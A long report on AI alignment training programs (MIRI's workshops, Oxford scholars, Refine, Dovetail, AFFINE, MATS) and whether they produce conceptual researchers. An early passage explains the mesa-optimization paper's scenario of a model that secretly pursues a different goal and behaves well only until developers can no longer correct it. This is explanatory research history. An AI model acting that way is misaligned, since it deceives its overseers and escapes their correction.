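*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known work that may have come out of the summer program. It analyzes how training can go wrong when the model being trained starts searching for ways to reach an objective. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer. The model's objective may differ from the one its developers were rewarding.

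On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger described a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. The model might learn to find the exit or the arrow, and nobody can tell which from its behavior in training, because the arrow is always at the exit. If developers then put it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, a model that learned to find the arrow will navigate skillfully to the wrong place. A more worrying model would have the arrow as its goal but understand that its developers were selecting for models that find the exit. It would head for the exit until they could no longer correct it. Hubinger guessed that most of the existential risk from AI came from failures of this general kind, though he admitted that nobody had an example of such deception at the time.

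The evidence that the paper grew out of the summer program is indirect. The organizers set aside 10 July 2018 for everyone to write up their ideas for the Alignment Forum. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists the 28 resulting posts, by 24 people. These people include four of the paper's five authors, Hubinger, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant. Judging by the titles, the post closest to the paper's subject was about when misaligned "subagents" can arise in classifiers, but someone else wrote it under a pseudonym. Hubinger and colleagues also thanked two others who posted that day, Demski and Linda Linsefors.

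But MIRI was already interested in the subject, and its interns spent part of that summer distilling early research on what it called subsystem alignment, the area to which it later assigned the paper. MIRI described Hubinger as an intern and Mikulik, Skalse and Chris van Merwijk as outside collaborators, but did not say that the program had brought them together. CHAI, a research center at Berkeley, lists Hubinger with MIRI's interns at a joint workshop that August, weeks after the program ended (CHAI 2018). The paper came out the following June. The summer program probably helped the authors meet and choose their subject, but the internship and nearly a year of further work also deserve credit.

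Garrabrant's career is a clearer success. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) announced that he would join after finishing a mathematics PhD, and called him one of the most impressive people to attend the first summer program. By 2018 he led MIRI's work on agent foundations. He already knew the mathematics when he arrived, which fits Wentworth's later view that short programs can find suitable people but can't give them years of technical study. MIRI also hired two other 2015 participants part time.

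Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI by early 2021 and later mentored at MATS. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who also wrote a post on the writing day, later helped organize ILIAD and joined the board of PIBBSS. Shlegeris moved to Redwood Research, the nonprofit that ran MLAB. Some of what these three learned at MIRI has probably reached newcomers through later programs, but mixed with much other material, because each of them had moved on to other interests.

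### MIRI changes direction

MIRI turned to technical research in 2013, and by 2015 its top goal was progress on the problems in its agent foundations agenda, according to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016). In 2017 it started new projects that required building software, including a search for kinds of machine reasoning that people could easily inspect, while continuing its work on agent foundations. It aimed to add ten researchers by the end of 2019, and noted that the skills it now needed were much easier to hire for. It also began keeping its research private by default.

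This change explains why MIRI wanted so many programmers at its workshops, but MIRI hasn't clearly explained why the workshops stopped. It says only that the most recent ones took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic, and that as of 2023 it wasn't actively planning more. The pandemic is an obvious reason to stop flying people to California in 2020, but a much weaker one for not having started again three years later. MIRI doesn't seem to have announced or explained the end of the summer program. MIRIx lasted, at least formally, until 2024, when MIRI was mostly interested in persuading governments and the public.

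In 2023 MIRI told supporters in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* that technical research was no longer its top priority. Its leaders thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction, and they had noticed politicians taking the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT. So they made research their third priority, after working for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans and explaining the danger to a wide audience. A MIRI employee later described one ambitious research push, in 2020 and 2021, as the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing.

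### The Agent Foundations team leaves

MIRI and its Agent Foundations team parted in mid-2024. Senior leaders had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's legal and financial structure but raise its own restricted funds. They decided that separation made the most sense. A MIRI employee explained that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although the employee thought it was better for the work to exist than not.

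One reader found this hard to reconcile with MIRI's new strategy. If governments do halt AI development, somebody has to use the extra time to solve the remaining problems, so the reader asked why MIRI didn't at least sponsor the people working on them. The MIRI employee replied that MIRI still funded some alignment research and was open to funding more. This answers the charge that MIRI had given up on research, but it doesn't explain why MIRI dropped this team in particular. Its leaders' lack of hope seems to be the whole explanation. MIRI wasn't short of money, since MIRI (2024) reported in December that it had just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had when it ran a fundraiser.

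A supporter of the team had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the researchers came to think they would be better off in an organization that believed in their work, where they could raise money and set their own agendas. Several people hoped for a loose organization that would host individual researchers without forcing them to agree on a plan.

No such home appeared, at least at first. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE, a name the 2026 seminar also uses) applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little, and the researchers mostly had to apply separately.

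When Demski (2024) wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he had been out of work for a little over a month. Discussions about his team's future, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He hadn't found funding, so he invited readers to support him with monthly payments. A commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters to earn a salary. At $50 a month, apparently the most he had thought to ask for, 150 people would bring in $90,000 a year. Others urged him to ask for more, and someone promptly signed up for $500.

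Demski planned to continue much as before. His main subject was tiling, which asks when an agent that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve properties such as safety. The proposal to make a system indifferent to shutdown fails partly because it doesn't ensure that such properties are preserved. Demski sees trust as the central difficulty. An agent can't predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, so it needs general reasons to trust that successor. People who build very capable AI face the same problem.

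He could still work on this, and he later taught at AFFINE. But he no longer had an employer that brought newcomers to him, and he had to spend time fundraising when he could have been teaching.

### The Oxford scholars

The Future of Humanity Institute offered its research scholars two years on a salary to explore large questions, which MIRI's programs never did. MIRI's leaders chose to stop supporting a kind of research they no longer believed in, whereas the institute still wanted to hire but Oxford's philosophy faculty wouldn't let it. Many junior researchers had already left by the time anyone could plan for the end.

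The Oxford scholars program would have been hard for anyone else to take over. A successor to MLAB needed exercises and someone to teach them. The Oxford scholars directed much of their own work, so a successor to their program would have needed to pay them for two years and bring together senior people from several fields who were willing to talk with them.

Of the early scholars whose plans the institute published, Max Daniel and van Merwijk, a co-author of the learned optimization paper, were the best placed to pass on what they had learned about AI safety or the program. Both took jobs at the institute, which no longer exists. Most of the others went into different fields, as should be expected of a program covering many subjects. A biosecurity researcher may have learned excellent judgement at Oxford, but is unlikely to teach it to a newcomer in AI safety.

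The selectors must also have learned a good deal. Judging by its acceptance rates, the program received roughly 400 applications in its first two rounds, and the selectors could later see which of their choices had worked out. Unless they recorded their reasons somewhere, only they know what they would do differently.

### What is on paper and what people remember

Much of the technical content is public. MIRI's researchers published papers, and the summer participants published their 28 posts. Garrabrant and Demski wrote *Embedded Agency*, which introduces MIRI's main research problems. Hubinger and colleagues ended their paper with a glossary so others could follow and reuse their terms.

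Garrabrant also wrote a set of exercises on fixed points, which introduce some of the main tools of agent foundations. A fixed point of a function is a value that the function leaves unchanged. Suppose a system predicts that it will take some action with probability *p*, but knowing the prediction changes the actual probability to 1 − *p*/2. The prediction is correct only if *p* = 1 − *p*/2, which gives *p* = 2/3. A learner can check this answer alone, just as ARENA's participants can run their code. But they would still need to judge whether a theorem about such predictions has anything to do with a dangerous AI system, which the exercise doesn't teach.

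Other knowledge survives in people who no longer have a program. Demski and Garrabrant presumably still know what they knew about agency when they left MIRI. Benson-Tilsen, another former MIRI researcher, doubts that people can get the understanding they need by reading. If he is right, newcomers still need to find these researchers, but they can no longer apply to spend two weeks with them.

Selection standards are the knowledge most likely to have been lost. The summer program's interviewers and the Oxford selectors made hundreds of judgements about people, but left only application forms, acceptance rates and a few general descriptions of what they wanted. Organizers have probably also forgotten practical details, such as which exercises worked after four days of CFAR training and which didn't. A new program could relearn these, though its mistakes along the way would make it worse for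 its first participants.

The fate of MIRI's private research is less clear. It may survive in files that nobody outside MIRI can read or in the memories of people who have left, or it may be lost. Newcomers can't use it either way, but any results that survive could still become public.

### Why a loss is hard to prove

Nobody measured what participants could do before and after these programs, so even if today's newcomers are bad at spotting flaws in proposals, the summer participants of 2018 may have been just as bad. The researchers who taught those participants can't make up for the missing measurements by listing everything they passed on, just as the laser builders couldn't list the details that made their lasers work.

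Participants' memories are an unreliable record of a program. Arthur wrote a long and careful account of a workshop he had recently attended. A speaker on simulating a worm's nervous system said Arthur had misreported his opinion, and Salamon and Shlegeris thought he had mistaken a personal habit of Salamon's for a rule. Arthur accepted several of the corrections and was alarmed at how much he had got wrong. Participants asked today what they learned in 2018 will probably be less accurate, because much more time has passed.

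The published record can also mislead. Garrabrant predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each of its research areas in 2018, and afterwards scored what it had published. He had predicted a 3 for both decision theory and embedded world-models, the study of how an agent can represent a world that contains it, but gave them a 2 and a 1 respectively. MIRI warned that the scores weren't a good guide to its overall progress, because it had kept more of its work private than Garrabrant expected. Years later, an outsider still can't tell how much of the shortfall was due to secrecy rather than failure.

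The people who had this knowledge may also have overestimated its value. Demski came to suspect that secrecy slowed MIRI's research by depriving it of outside criticism. Researchers who rarely hear objections can become confident in bad judgement as easily as in good.

The most convincing evidence that MIRI's researchers knew things their papers left out would be a few cases like those Collins found among the laser builders. A group studying the papers would get stuck for months, then move on after a former MIRI researcher listened for an hour and explained the mistake. But once everyone with the skill has retired or lost interest, a stuck group can't know whether somebody in 2018 could have helped or whether the problem was always too hard. In 2024 Demski was experimenting with opening some of his research calls to the public, which gave outsiders a chance to bring him a problem while he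 was still working in the area.

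## Can a program train conceptual researchers?

Closing MIRI's workshops and the Oxford scholarships was a serious loss only if programs like them can turn newcomers into conceptual researchers. If they can't, most of the people who became good theorists would have done so anyway, and the field lost little besides some introductions and a few weeks that participants enjoyed.

MIRI and Oxford never tested whether a program can train conceptual researchers, but the organizers of three later programs have written unusually frank accounts of their own attempts. Refine, at the London company Conjecture, looked for people who would start new research agendas. Dovetail gives problems in agent foundations to people who are strong in mathematics. AFFINE spends a month helping newcomers understand why alignment is hard.

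| | Refine | Dovetail | AFFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Researchers with radically different agendas | Researchers who can work on the group's agenda | People who deeply understand the problem |
| Selection | Five resourceful people with unusual ideas | A handful of people ready for graduate-level mathematics | Thirty fast learners who work well with others |
| Method | Repeated feedback from one generalist mentor | Mathematical projects with regular meetings | Peer tutoring, talks and some mentoring |
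| Length | Three months | Ten weeks to three months, with extensions | One month |
| Output | About 25 forum posts | Explainers, small results and a paper | None required |
| Measure of success | New agendas | Mathematical results | Depth of understanding |

### Five people and no new agendas

Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, believed that none of the existing approaches would solve alignment and that many more people needed to try different ones. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he blamed the lack of variety partly on mentorship. Newcomers who learn from an established researcher also absorb that researcher's assumptions about what the problem is. Someone whose mentor thinks mainly about rewards, for example, might try a dozen ways to adjust the reward for shutting down and never ask whether the system should be pursuing rewards at all.

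Shimi also thought people exaggerated how much newcomers need to know. He believed a few key ideas were more useful than the whole literature, and that much good conceptual work used only basic mathematics, which Wentworth would surely dispute. But a newcomer who started alone would struggle to get any feedback.

So Refine had one generalist mentor, Shimi, who would criticize any approach without steering people toward an agenda of his own. Participants were to spend two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people can know anything about alignment. For the next ten weeks they would propose ideas and discuss the assumptions and limits of each with Shimi. If an idea raised promising new questions, the participant would pursue them. Otherwise they would write up what they had learned and try something else.

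Five people took part between August and October 2022. A few weeks later, Shimi wrote in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that none of them had arrived at a radically different agenda of their own. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they had to learn more before working on alignment directly.

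Participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which Shimi found exciting. All the participants said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers thought the participants had finished with a deep understanding of the problem, although others were more negative. At least two participants had a head start, since Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Linda Linsefors had posted during the writing day at MIRI's summer program four years earlier.

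Shimi found faults at every stage. He had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (a community devoted to better reasoning), so he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. He thought independent conceptual researchers had to be eager to start, able to bear the emotional and material difficulties of working alone, good at generating ideas and willing to change their minds. Most of his participants were strong in these traits, but each had at least one to improve.

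He was also unhappy with his teaching. He had mostly discussed two concepts and given feedback, and now thought participants should begin with explicit exercises, a tour of the whole field and a lot of practice finding flaws in accounts of alignment. They could then have explained their ideas in terms a mentor would quickly understand. This would probably have helped, but a tour of the field would also have taught them some of the assumptions that Refine was supposed to avoid.

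Zero successes out of five is weaker evidence against the program than it may seem. Shimi wanted to produce researchers like Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy, so even one success in ten would have been valuable. A program with that success rate would still get zero out of five about 59 percent of the time. Shimi also counted successes within weeks of the program's end, whereas Wentworth estimated that newcomers typically take about five years to reach a plausibly useful idea.

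Outside judges could have made the result more informative. Kosoy, Hubinger, Wentworth, Steve Byrnes and Ramana Kumar had agreed to assess at least a few participants' work. Shimi's retrospective mentions feedback from alignment researchers in general but gives no verdicts on particular pieces of work.

Refine's poor result was only one reason he stopped. Running the program properly would have taken more effort, and he had begun to doubt its aim, because training people to find new directions leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment. He already had a plan for answering that question with his own team at Conjecture. He also thought he was worse at building the field than most people who did it, and MATS was expanding.

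In the comments on Conjecture's retrospective, he said he had talked to MATS's organizers about how scientists learn from productive mistakes and had given them a short reading list on the history of science. He believed they would use some of this in a future round and were already trying to show scholars more of the field than one mentor's view. The main thing he didn't expect MATS to do was reach people with very different backgrounds, though he thought PIBBSS might.

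Another commenter pointed out that MATS was built around apprenticeship and didn't emphasize new agendas. Someone who attended the 2021–22 pilot remembered that round as more open-ended and more focused on diversity than later ones. So Shimi was relying on MATS to continue some of Refine's work while MATS was moving closer to the kind of mentorship he had designed Refine to avoid.

### Theorems at Dovetail

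Altair recruits people to Dovetail to work on problems he already considers important. For his first fellowship, which he advertised in September 2024, he chose three of 14 applicants and added someone from his earlier AI Safety Camp project. He turned down some people because they knew too little mathematics, and others because they knew so much that he couldn't help them.

Dovetail's report on the first three months lists four explainers of existing research, two posts with small original results and two with ideas that the fellows had not yet put into mathematical form. Altair likes explainers because writing one shows people exactly where their understanding stops. The group wrote no papers because he didn't think any of its results deserved one. He suspected that three months was too short for agent foundations, but also that a more skilled leader might have got further.

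The fellows had done much less than three months of full-time work. By mid-February 2025 Altair had paid for about 1,000 hours, or 250 per person, which is a little over six full-time weeks. He later estimated that newcomers need about six weeks to get up to speed. On that estimate, even two small results were a decent return, and he extended the fellowship by another four months.

Altair wrote that he couldn't keep up with the technical details of all the fellows' four separate projects, and that he had not produced a result in three years of research. His lack of results is a reason for concern by analogy with the TEA laser, since every laboratory that taught another to build one had built one itself. But Altair had been a MIRI fellow and a MATS scholar, and he may well have learned to recognize a good question before he could answer one.

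Dovetail (2025) used a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to offer ten-week fellowships, paid at £36,000 a year, that could be extended to a full year. Altair and his colleague Alfred Harwood paid promising applicants £200 to spend six to ten hours developing a research proposal, then questioned them about it for an hour. This process tests research judgement more directly than an application form or a coding exam. A later selector could also compare the proposal with the applicant's eventual work.

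Dovetail warned applicants that ten weeks was usually too short to get results, but Santiago Cifuentes got one in about three months. He started in November 2025, according to Dovetail's introduction of its fellows, and his paper is dated 4 February 2026. He extended a theorem by Richens and colleagues, which shows that an agent capable of achieving a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its world, in the sense that someone could reconstruct the world's behavior just by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does.

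For example, suppose a robot can push a door that opens with an unknown probability *p*. An experimenter tells the robot that it can succeed either by moving left first and having the door open at most *k* times in the next ten pushes, or by moving right first and having it open more than *k* times. A robot that is good at achieving goals will choose the likelier option. If it goes right when *k* is 6 and left when *k* is 7, the experimenter can estimate that *p* is about 0.7. (If *p* is 0.7, those choices succeed about 65 and 62 percent of the time.) More pushes make the estimate more precise, and repeating the procedure for other actions gradually reveals how the whole environment works.

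Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and can always see the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent can't choose at random very often, even to hide what it knows, without failing at its goals. Suppose its chance of achieving any goal is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. It then has to favor the likelier option whenever that option's probability is above 1/(2(1 − *δ*)). If *δ* is 0.1, the threshold is about 56 percent, so the robot would still usually go right when *k* is 6 and left when *k* is 7, but the experimenter would have to ask more than once. The method stops working when *δ* reaches one half, because a robot that tossed a coin would then be good enough.

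Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required. This partly answers one of the sample problems in Dovetail's advertisement, which asked for a more plausible set of goals. But the framework still assumes a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can therefore recover from any mistake, so the framework doesn't cover the permanent mistakes that people in alignment worry about most.

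Cifuentes's success suggests that a program can give a capable mathematician a clear problem and get a theorem within a few months. It is weaker evidence that a program can teach people to find such problems, because Richens and colleagues had already chosen the question and proved the first version. Cifuentes also hoped to find a more general definition of a world model, which would require more judgement about which concepts are worth having.

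Another fellow, Winter Cross, worked on whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Dovetail's *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* models an agent's way of choosing actions as a simple machine with finitely many internal states and examines what reliable behavior implies about the machine's structure. Dovetail's schedule of fellows' talks in early 2026 also includes an introduction to computational mechanics, a project on world models and another on whether rewards can express every goal. A program like this needs people to stay in the field if it is to produce more than a few isolated theorems. Cross stayed in agent foundations and has since written about when unlimited optimization would be catastrophic.

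### A month without required results

AFFINE's organizers distrust programs that expect results within months. AFFINE's retrospective argues that the field hasn't settled on its basic concepts, so the only dependable way to produce something quickly is to adopt a framework too early and work inside it. A newcomer with ten weeks to work on the off-switch problem might define a safe system as one that is indifferent to being shut down, then prove a theorem about indifferent systems. The proof could be correct and the system still unsafe, because an indifferent system has no reason to keep its switch working. But the newcomer would have a publication and some reputation based on that definition, which would discourage them from reconsidering it.

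The argument is plausible, but people can also discover what is wrong with a framework by working inside it. A newcomer trying to prove that indifferent systems were safe might have noticed the neglected switch when the proof failed.

AFFINE's seminar did not ask participants to do any research. Its call for applicants, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, describes a program in which participants would read about a topic, discuss it and then check that they understood it by teaching it to someone else. The organizers built an app where people could list topics they were willing to explain. Thirty people came, and by the organizers' account they learned mostly from one another, although the mentors included Demski and Kosoy. The organizers thought that good mentors were scarce and that close supervision discouraged newcomers from thinking for themselves, a worry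 much like Shimi's.

Participants found it hard to believe that nobody wanted results from them, and kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. One recalled in a comment under AFFINE's retrospective that, halfway through the month, the organizers called everyone together and told them to stop concentrating on work they could show to others. The organizers eventually found it was enough to say plainly that they wanted ambitious theory, not problems anyone could make much progress on in a month. Participants had reason to be suspicious, though, because AFFINE had said it hoped to choose about ten of them for a year-long fellowship.

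Johannes Mayer doubted the teaching plan before the seminar began. In a comment on AFFINE's fundraising appeal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), he said the organizers didn't seem to know which mental skills alignment research requires or how to teach them. His own students had avoided the hard problems by studying linear algebra or reading other people's work, which could be difficult but gave them an obvious next step. He thought Wentworth had seriously tried to teach the necessary skills in his MATS stream but had covered only a fraction of them.

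Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, replied that the month was mainly for understanding the problem. The most promising participants would work on research skills over the following 11 months, and even then he didn't expect most people to acquire them. Benson-Tilsen recommended funding the seminar but wanted the fellowship too, because he thought learning to approach the real problem probably takes several years. He warned that without longer support, what people learned in the month might go to waste.

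A private donor paid for AFFINE's seminar, which was meant to explain the problem. The longer fellowship was meant to train researchers, but it was still only a plan when the seminar ended, so AFFINE has not tried that part.

Richard Ngo, who later became a mentor at AFFINE, thought that asking applicants to be good team players could exclude some of the best scientists. The organizer plex replied that AFFINE wanted to keep disagreeable people who cared about the truth, and was mainly trying to avoid people so overconfident that they made good conversation impossible. Refine had looked for unusual thinkers but put less emphasis on how well they would teach one another. AFFINE needed unusual thinkers who could also teach, because most of its teachers were participants.

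AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January. Its organizers plan to study Wentworth's MATS stream and MIRI's workshops first, and they are talking to the people who run PIBBSS. It is encouraging that they want to learn from earlier programs. But apparently nobody had given them a good account of how the earlier workshops were taught, even though several former MIRI people were involved in their first seminar.

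### What a good score can hide

A month after the seminar, participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. The organizers call these numbers really good, but also say they don't matter.

Pivotal (2026) runs a very different program, a nine-week fellowship in London in which each fellow works on a research project with a mentor. Fellows also rated it 9.1 for how likely they were to recommend it, though the organizers warn that satisfaction isn't the same as research impact. Refine's participants were just as enthusiastic, yet its founder judged that the program had failed at its main aim. Evidently, one can't use a high recommendation score to tell these programs apart or to judge whether any of them trains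 conceptual researchers.

The 8.6 is more relevant, because AFFINE was trying to improve people's understanding. But participants rated how much the seminar had affected their thinking, so someone who confidently misunderstood the problem could still have given it a 10. Even if they had all understood the problem perfectly, a month would have been too short to show what they could do with that understanding. Cifuentes needed about three months to extend an existing theorem, and someone looking for a new approach might spend that long on an idea that doesn't work.

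Counting publications would be no better. Anthropic reports that more than 65 percent of the over 200 fellows in its program have published work from it. Publications are a reasonable measure there because fellows come to carry out research projects with Anthropic's mentors. By the same measure, Refine would look very productive, with about five posts per person in three months, and AFFINE would look like a waste of money because it asked people not to write papers.

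### A fair test

So far, there is decent evidence that a program can help people who are strong in mathematics do useful work in agent foundations, but hardly any evidence that a program can produce people who open up new directions. A fair test would need to follow participants for at least five years and compare them with similar people who didn't attend.

The simplest way to find similar people is to draw lots, an idea Kidd has discussed for MATS. AFFINE received so many applications that it added an online version of the seminar. If the organizers had found 60 applicants they wanted to admit, they could have picked 30 at random and followed the other 30 as a comparison group. The comparison group should get the same amount of money to study alone, because otherwise the test might only show that people learn more when they are paid for their time. AFFINE's minimum budget of $179,520 comes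 to about $6,000 for each of its 30 participants, enough for a month or two of modest living.

Everyone would criticize several unfamiliar safety proposals at the start and a new set a year later. After three years and again after five, experienced researchers would read each person's best work without knowing which group its author had been in. They would judge whether the work addressed an important problem and took a new approach, and check whether anyone else had built on it. The judges would have to include people who disagree with one another about alignment, or participants might score well just for sharing the judges' opinions. Dropouts would count too, because a program that produces two excellent papers but drives everyone else out of the field may not have done well.

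Such a test would have to be large, because success is rare. Suppose 2 percent of people who study alone are leading a worthwhile new line of research after five years, compared with 10 percent of those who attended the program. With 30 people in each group, the expected numbers of successes would be 0.6 and 3, and chance could easily produce the same difference. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even this fivefold improvement. It would take five seminars of 30 people to fill the program group. With two seminars a year, the last participants would reach the five-year mark about seven years after the first seminar began. It might be even harder to find another 140 equally promising people for the comparison group.

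Many of them would also join another program in the meantime. Bagiński had been a PIBBSS fellow with Benson-Tilsen as his mentor before he started AFFINE, and Linsefors went from Refine to mentoring at AFFINE. PIBBSS (2026) is recruiting about 20 researchers for a fellowship in Cape Town that starts in November. If the comparison group can go there instead, the test will measure what AFFINE adds when newcomers have other options. A funder needs to know this when deciding whether to pay for another seminar. But newcomers had far fewer options when MIRI held its first summer program in 2015, so even a large and careful test today could underestimate what that program did for them.

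## Has the range of new researchers narrowed, and why?

Newcomers have many more programs to choose from than in 2015, but those programs may be sending them toward a smaller variety of work. People who complain about this can mean that newcomers study fewer questions or crowd into one of them, that they come from fewer academic disciplines, or that they work in fewer ways. The last would happen if, say, everyone ran experiments that a mentor proposed and nobody spent months trying to define a concept. One kind of narrowing can happen without the others, since a program could recruit a philosopher and a physicist and have both of them test language models for deception.

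A group can also grow while its share of the field shrinks. Suppose a field has 200 researchers, 40 of whom do theory, and five years later it has 2,000, of whom 100 do theory. The number of theorists has more than doubled, but their share has fallen from 20 percent to 5 percent. Theorists have more potential collaborators, but a newcomer who meets a researcher at random is a quarter as likely to meet a theorist.

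### Mentors who study agency

MATS is the easiest program to start with because it is large and names its mentors. In the November 2025 discussion of its recruitment, one commenter recalled that roughly the third cohort had six mentors working on the principles of agency: Wentworth, Kosoy, Nate Soares, Vivek Hebbar, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman. The newest cohort had five mentors under the heading "Agency". By the commenter's count, two of those five worked on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for people) and one worked mostly on AI consciousness and welfare, which left Richard Ngo and Oliver Richardson working on the principles of agency.

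The names are correct. SERI announced 17 mentors for winter 2022–23, including all six. Ngo was also among the 17, but the commenter counted him only in the later cohort, perhaps because his research had changed. By July 2025, MATS had confirmed Richardson and 45 others for winter 2026, and it later named Ngo in its call for applicants.

The two should be counted out of all the MATS mentors that winter, of whom there were more than 50, because the five were only one track. Counted that way, the share fell from 35 percent, or six out of 17, to less than 4 percent. Two out of five would instead show a rise.

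The number of mentors studying agency fell from six to two, and the number of people they trained may have fallen more steeply. In winter 2022–23, MATS had 58 fellows (formerly called scholars), or 3.4 per mentor. By winter 2026, it had fewer than 1.8 per mentor. If the mentors studying agency took an average number of fellows, they were training about 20 people in early 2023 and three or four in early 2026. The real numbers could be quite different, because some mentors take more fellows than others and some share them.

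The table adds the other cohorts with useful figures. The last column also includes people working on newer mathematical theories of trained networks.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Working on principles of agency | Including newer theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | At least 2 | At least 2 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 1 | 3 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | More than 50 | 2 | At least 6 |
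| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 planned | At least 1 stream | At least 2 streams |
| Autumn 2026 | – | – | 2 streams | 5 streams |

The summer 2022 totals come from *Dane Sherburn*, a MATS page about a former scholar. Kidd and colleagues had named Wentworth and Armstrong among that round's mentors. Of the six, only Kosoy returned for winter 2023–24. A looser definition would also include Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who study cooperation and conflict between agents, but the commenter had not counted Clifton in the earlier cohort.

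Abram Demski is the most important addition since then. MATS advertised an agent foundations stream with him for summer 2026 and lists it again among eight theory streams for the autumn, so newcomers can again apply to work with a former MIRI researcher. By default, each fellow gets an hour a week alone with Demski and two hours in a group, or about 30 hours over a ten-week program. Among other questions, he studies when a reasoner with limited computing power should come to trust another.

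Demski's stream also has an unusually explicit selection standard, which describes an applicant's fit as "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". By that formula, someone who scores 5 out of 10 on both (a product of 25) is a much better fit than someone who scores 9 on one and 1 on the other (a product of 9). A later mentor could at least try to apply the same rule.

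The other autumn stream on agency looks at how agents model, merge with and threaten one another. An earlier version of the list, which MATS published under the same autumn dates, included only one stream on agency, Demski's. The difference between one mentor and two means little, because one person's change of plans can double or halve a count this small, but the fall from six is harder to dismiss.

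### Narrower, then wider

By MATS's count, 52 percent of the final presentations from its fifth cohort, in winter 2023–24, featured interpretability. That is slightly higher than the recollection that a third to a half of the cohort's projects were on the subject.

MATS had about 60 scholars in a field that it estimated at 500 technical researchers, and it worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally change the field's composition. It planned to reduce the share of interpretability and to support mentors in AI governance.

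By autumn 2026, MATS applicants could choose among seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. The last two were running for the first time. A simple measure of variety is the chance that two fellows picked at random work on the same subject. With 52 percent on interpretability, that chance was at least 27 percent (0.52 × 0.52). With seven tracks of equal size, it would be 14 percent. The tracks surely aren't equal in size, and the empirical track covers several subjects, but MATS as a whole probably has a wider range of topics than it did in early 2024.

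However, a biosecurity track doesn't help someone who wants to study agency. A program can add some subjects while losing others, and the complaint is specifically about losing agent foundations.

Surveys suggest that agent foundations is a small part of the whole field too. Shallow Review, which sorts technical AI safety research by agenda, lists 21 papers in this area: 10 under agent foundations, 4 under tiling agents (Demski's subject), and 7 under "high-actuation spaces", which deals with whether current safety methods would still work if AI ran on a very different kind of hardware.

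Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full time on interpretability research that doesn't fit its main categories. This figure can't be expressed as a ratio to the paper counts because it counts people. But it seems like a fair number of researchers for the uncategorized work of one empirical field. Some of that work is theoretical, such as attempts to apply renormalization, a method physicists use to describe a system at coarser and coarser scales. Counting all interpretability as experimental would miss this theoretical work.

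### Theories of trained networks

Several newer kinds of theory, less familiar than MIRI's work, start from the networks people actually train. Counting them changes the result considerably. At least six of the winter 2026 mentors worked on agency or one of these theories, about the same number as in winter 2022–23, although six was now less than 12 percent of all mentors.

Singular learning theory studies why training leads a network to one solution rather than another that fits the data about as well. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1, and its error is (*ab*)². The error is zero if either number is zero, and picking both at random gives an error below 0.0001 about 5.6 percent of the time. If the error were *a*² + *b*², a solution would be much harder to find, because both numbers would have to be close to zero, and a random choice would succeed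 only about 0.008 percent of the time.

The theory summarizes this with a number called the learning coefficient, *λ*, which is smaller when more of the nearby settings work almost as well. Given *n* training examples, an idealized learner picks the solution with the lower value of *nL* + *λ* log *n*, where *L* is the average error. For example, with 1,000 examples, a crude rule with an error of 0.02 and a *λ* of 5 scores about 55, while an exact rule with no error and a *λ* of 20 scores about 138, so the learner picks the crude rule. With 10,000 examples, the scores are about 246 and 184, so it switches to the exact rule. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the theory gives researchers a reason to look for sudden changes in how a network solves a problem, including ones that ordinary tests might miss.

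MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* describes a stream on this subject that takes both theoretical projects, such as proving that a sampling method eventually gives the right answer, and empirical ones, such as studying how a model unlearns something. Hoogland was a MATS scholar in winter 2022–23. He founded Timaeus, a research group that applies the theory to AI safety, and was mentoring at MATS by the following winter.

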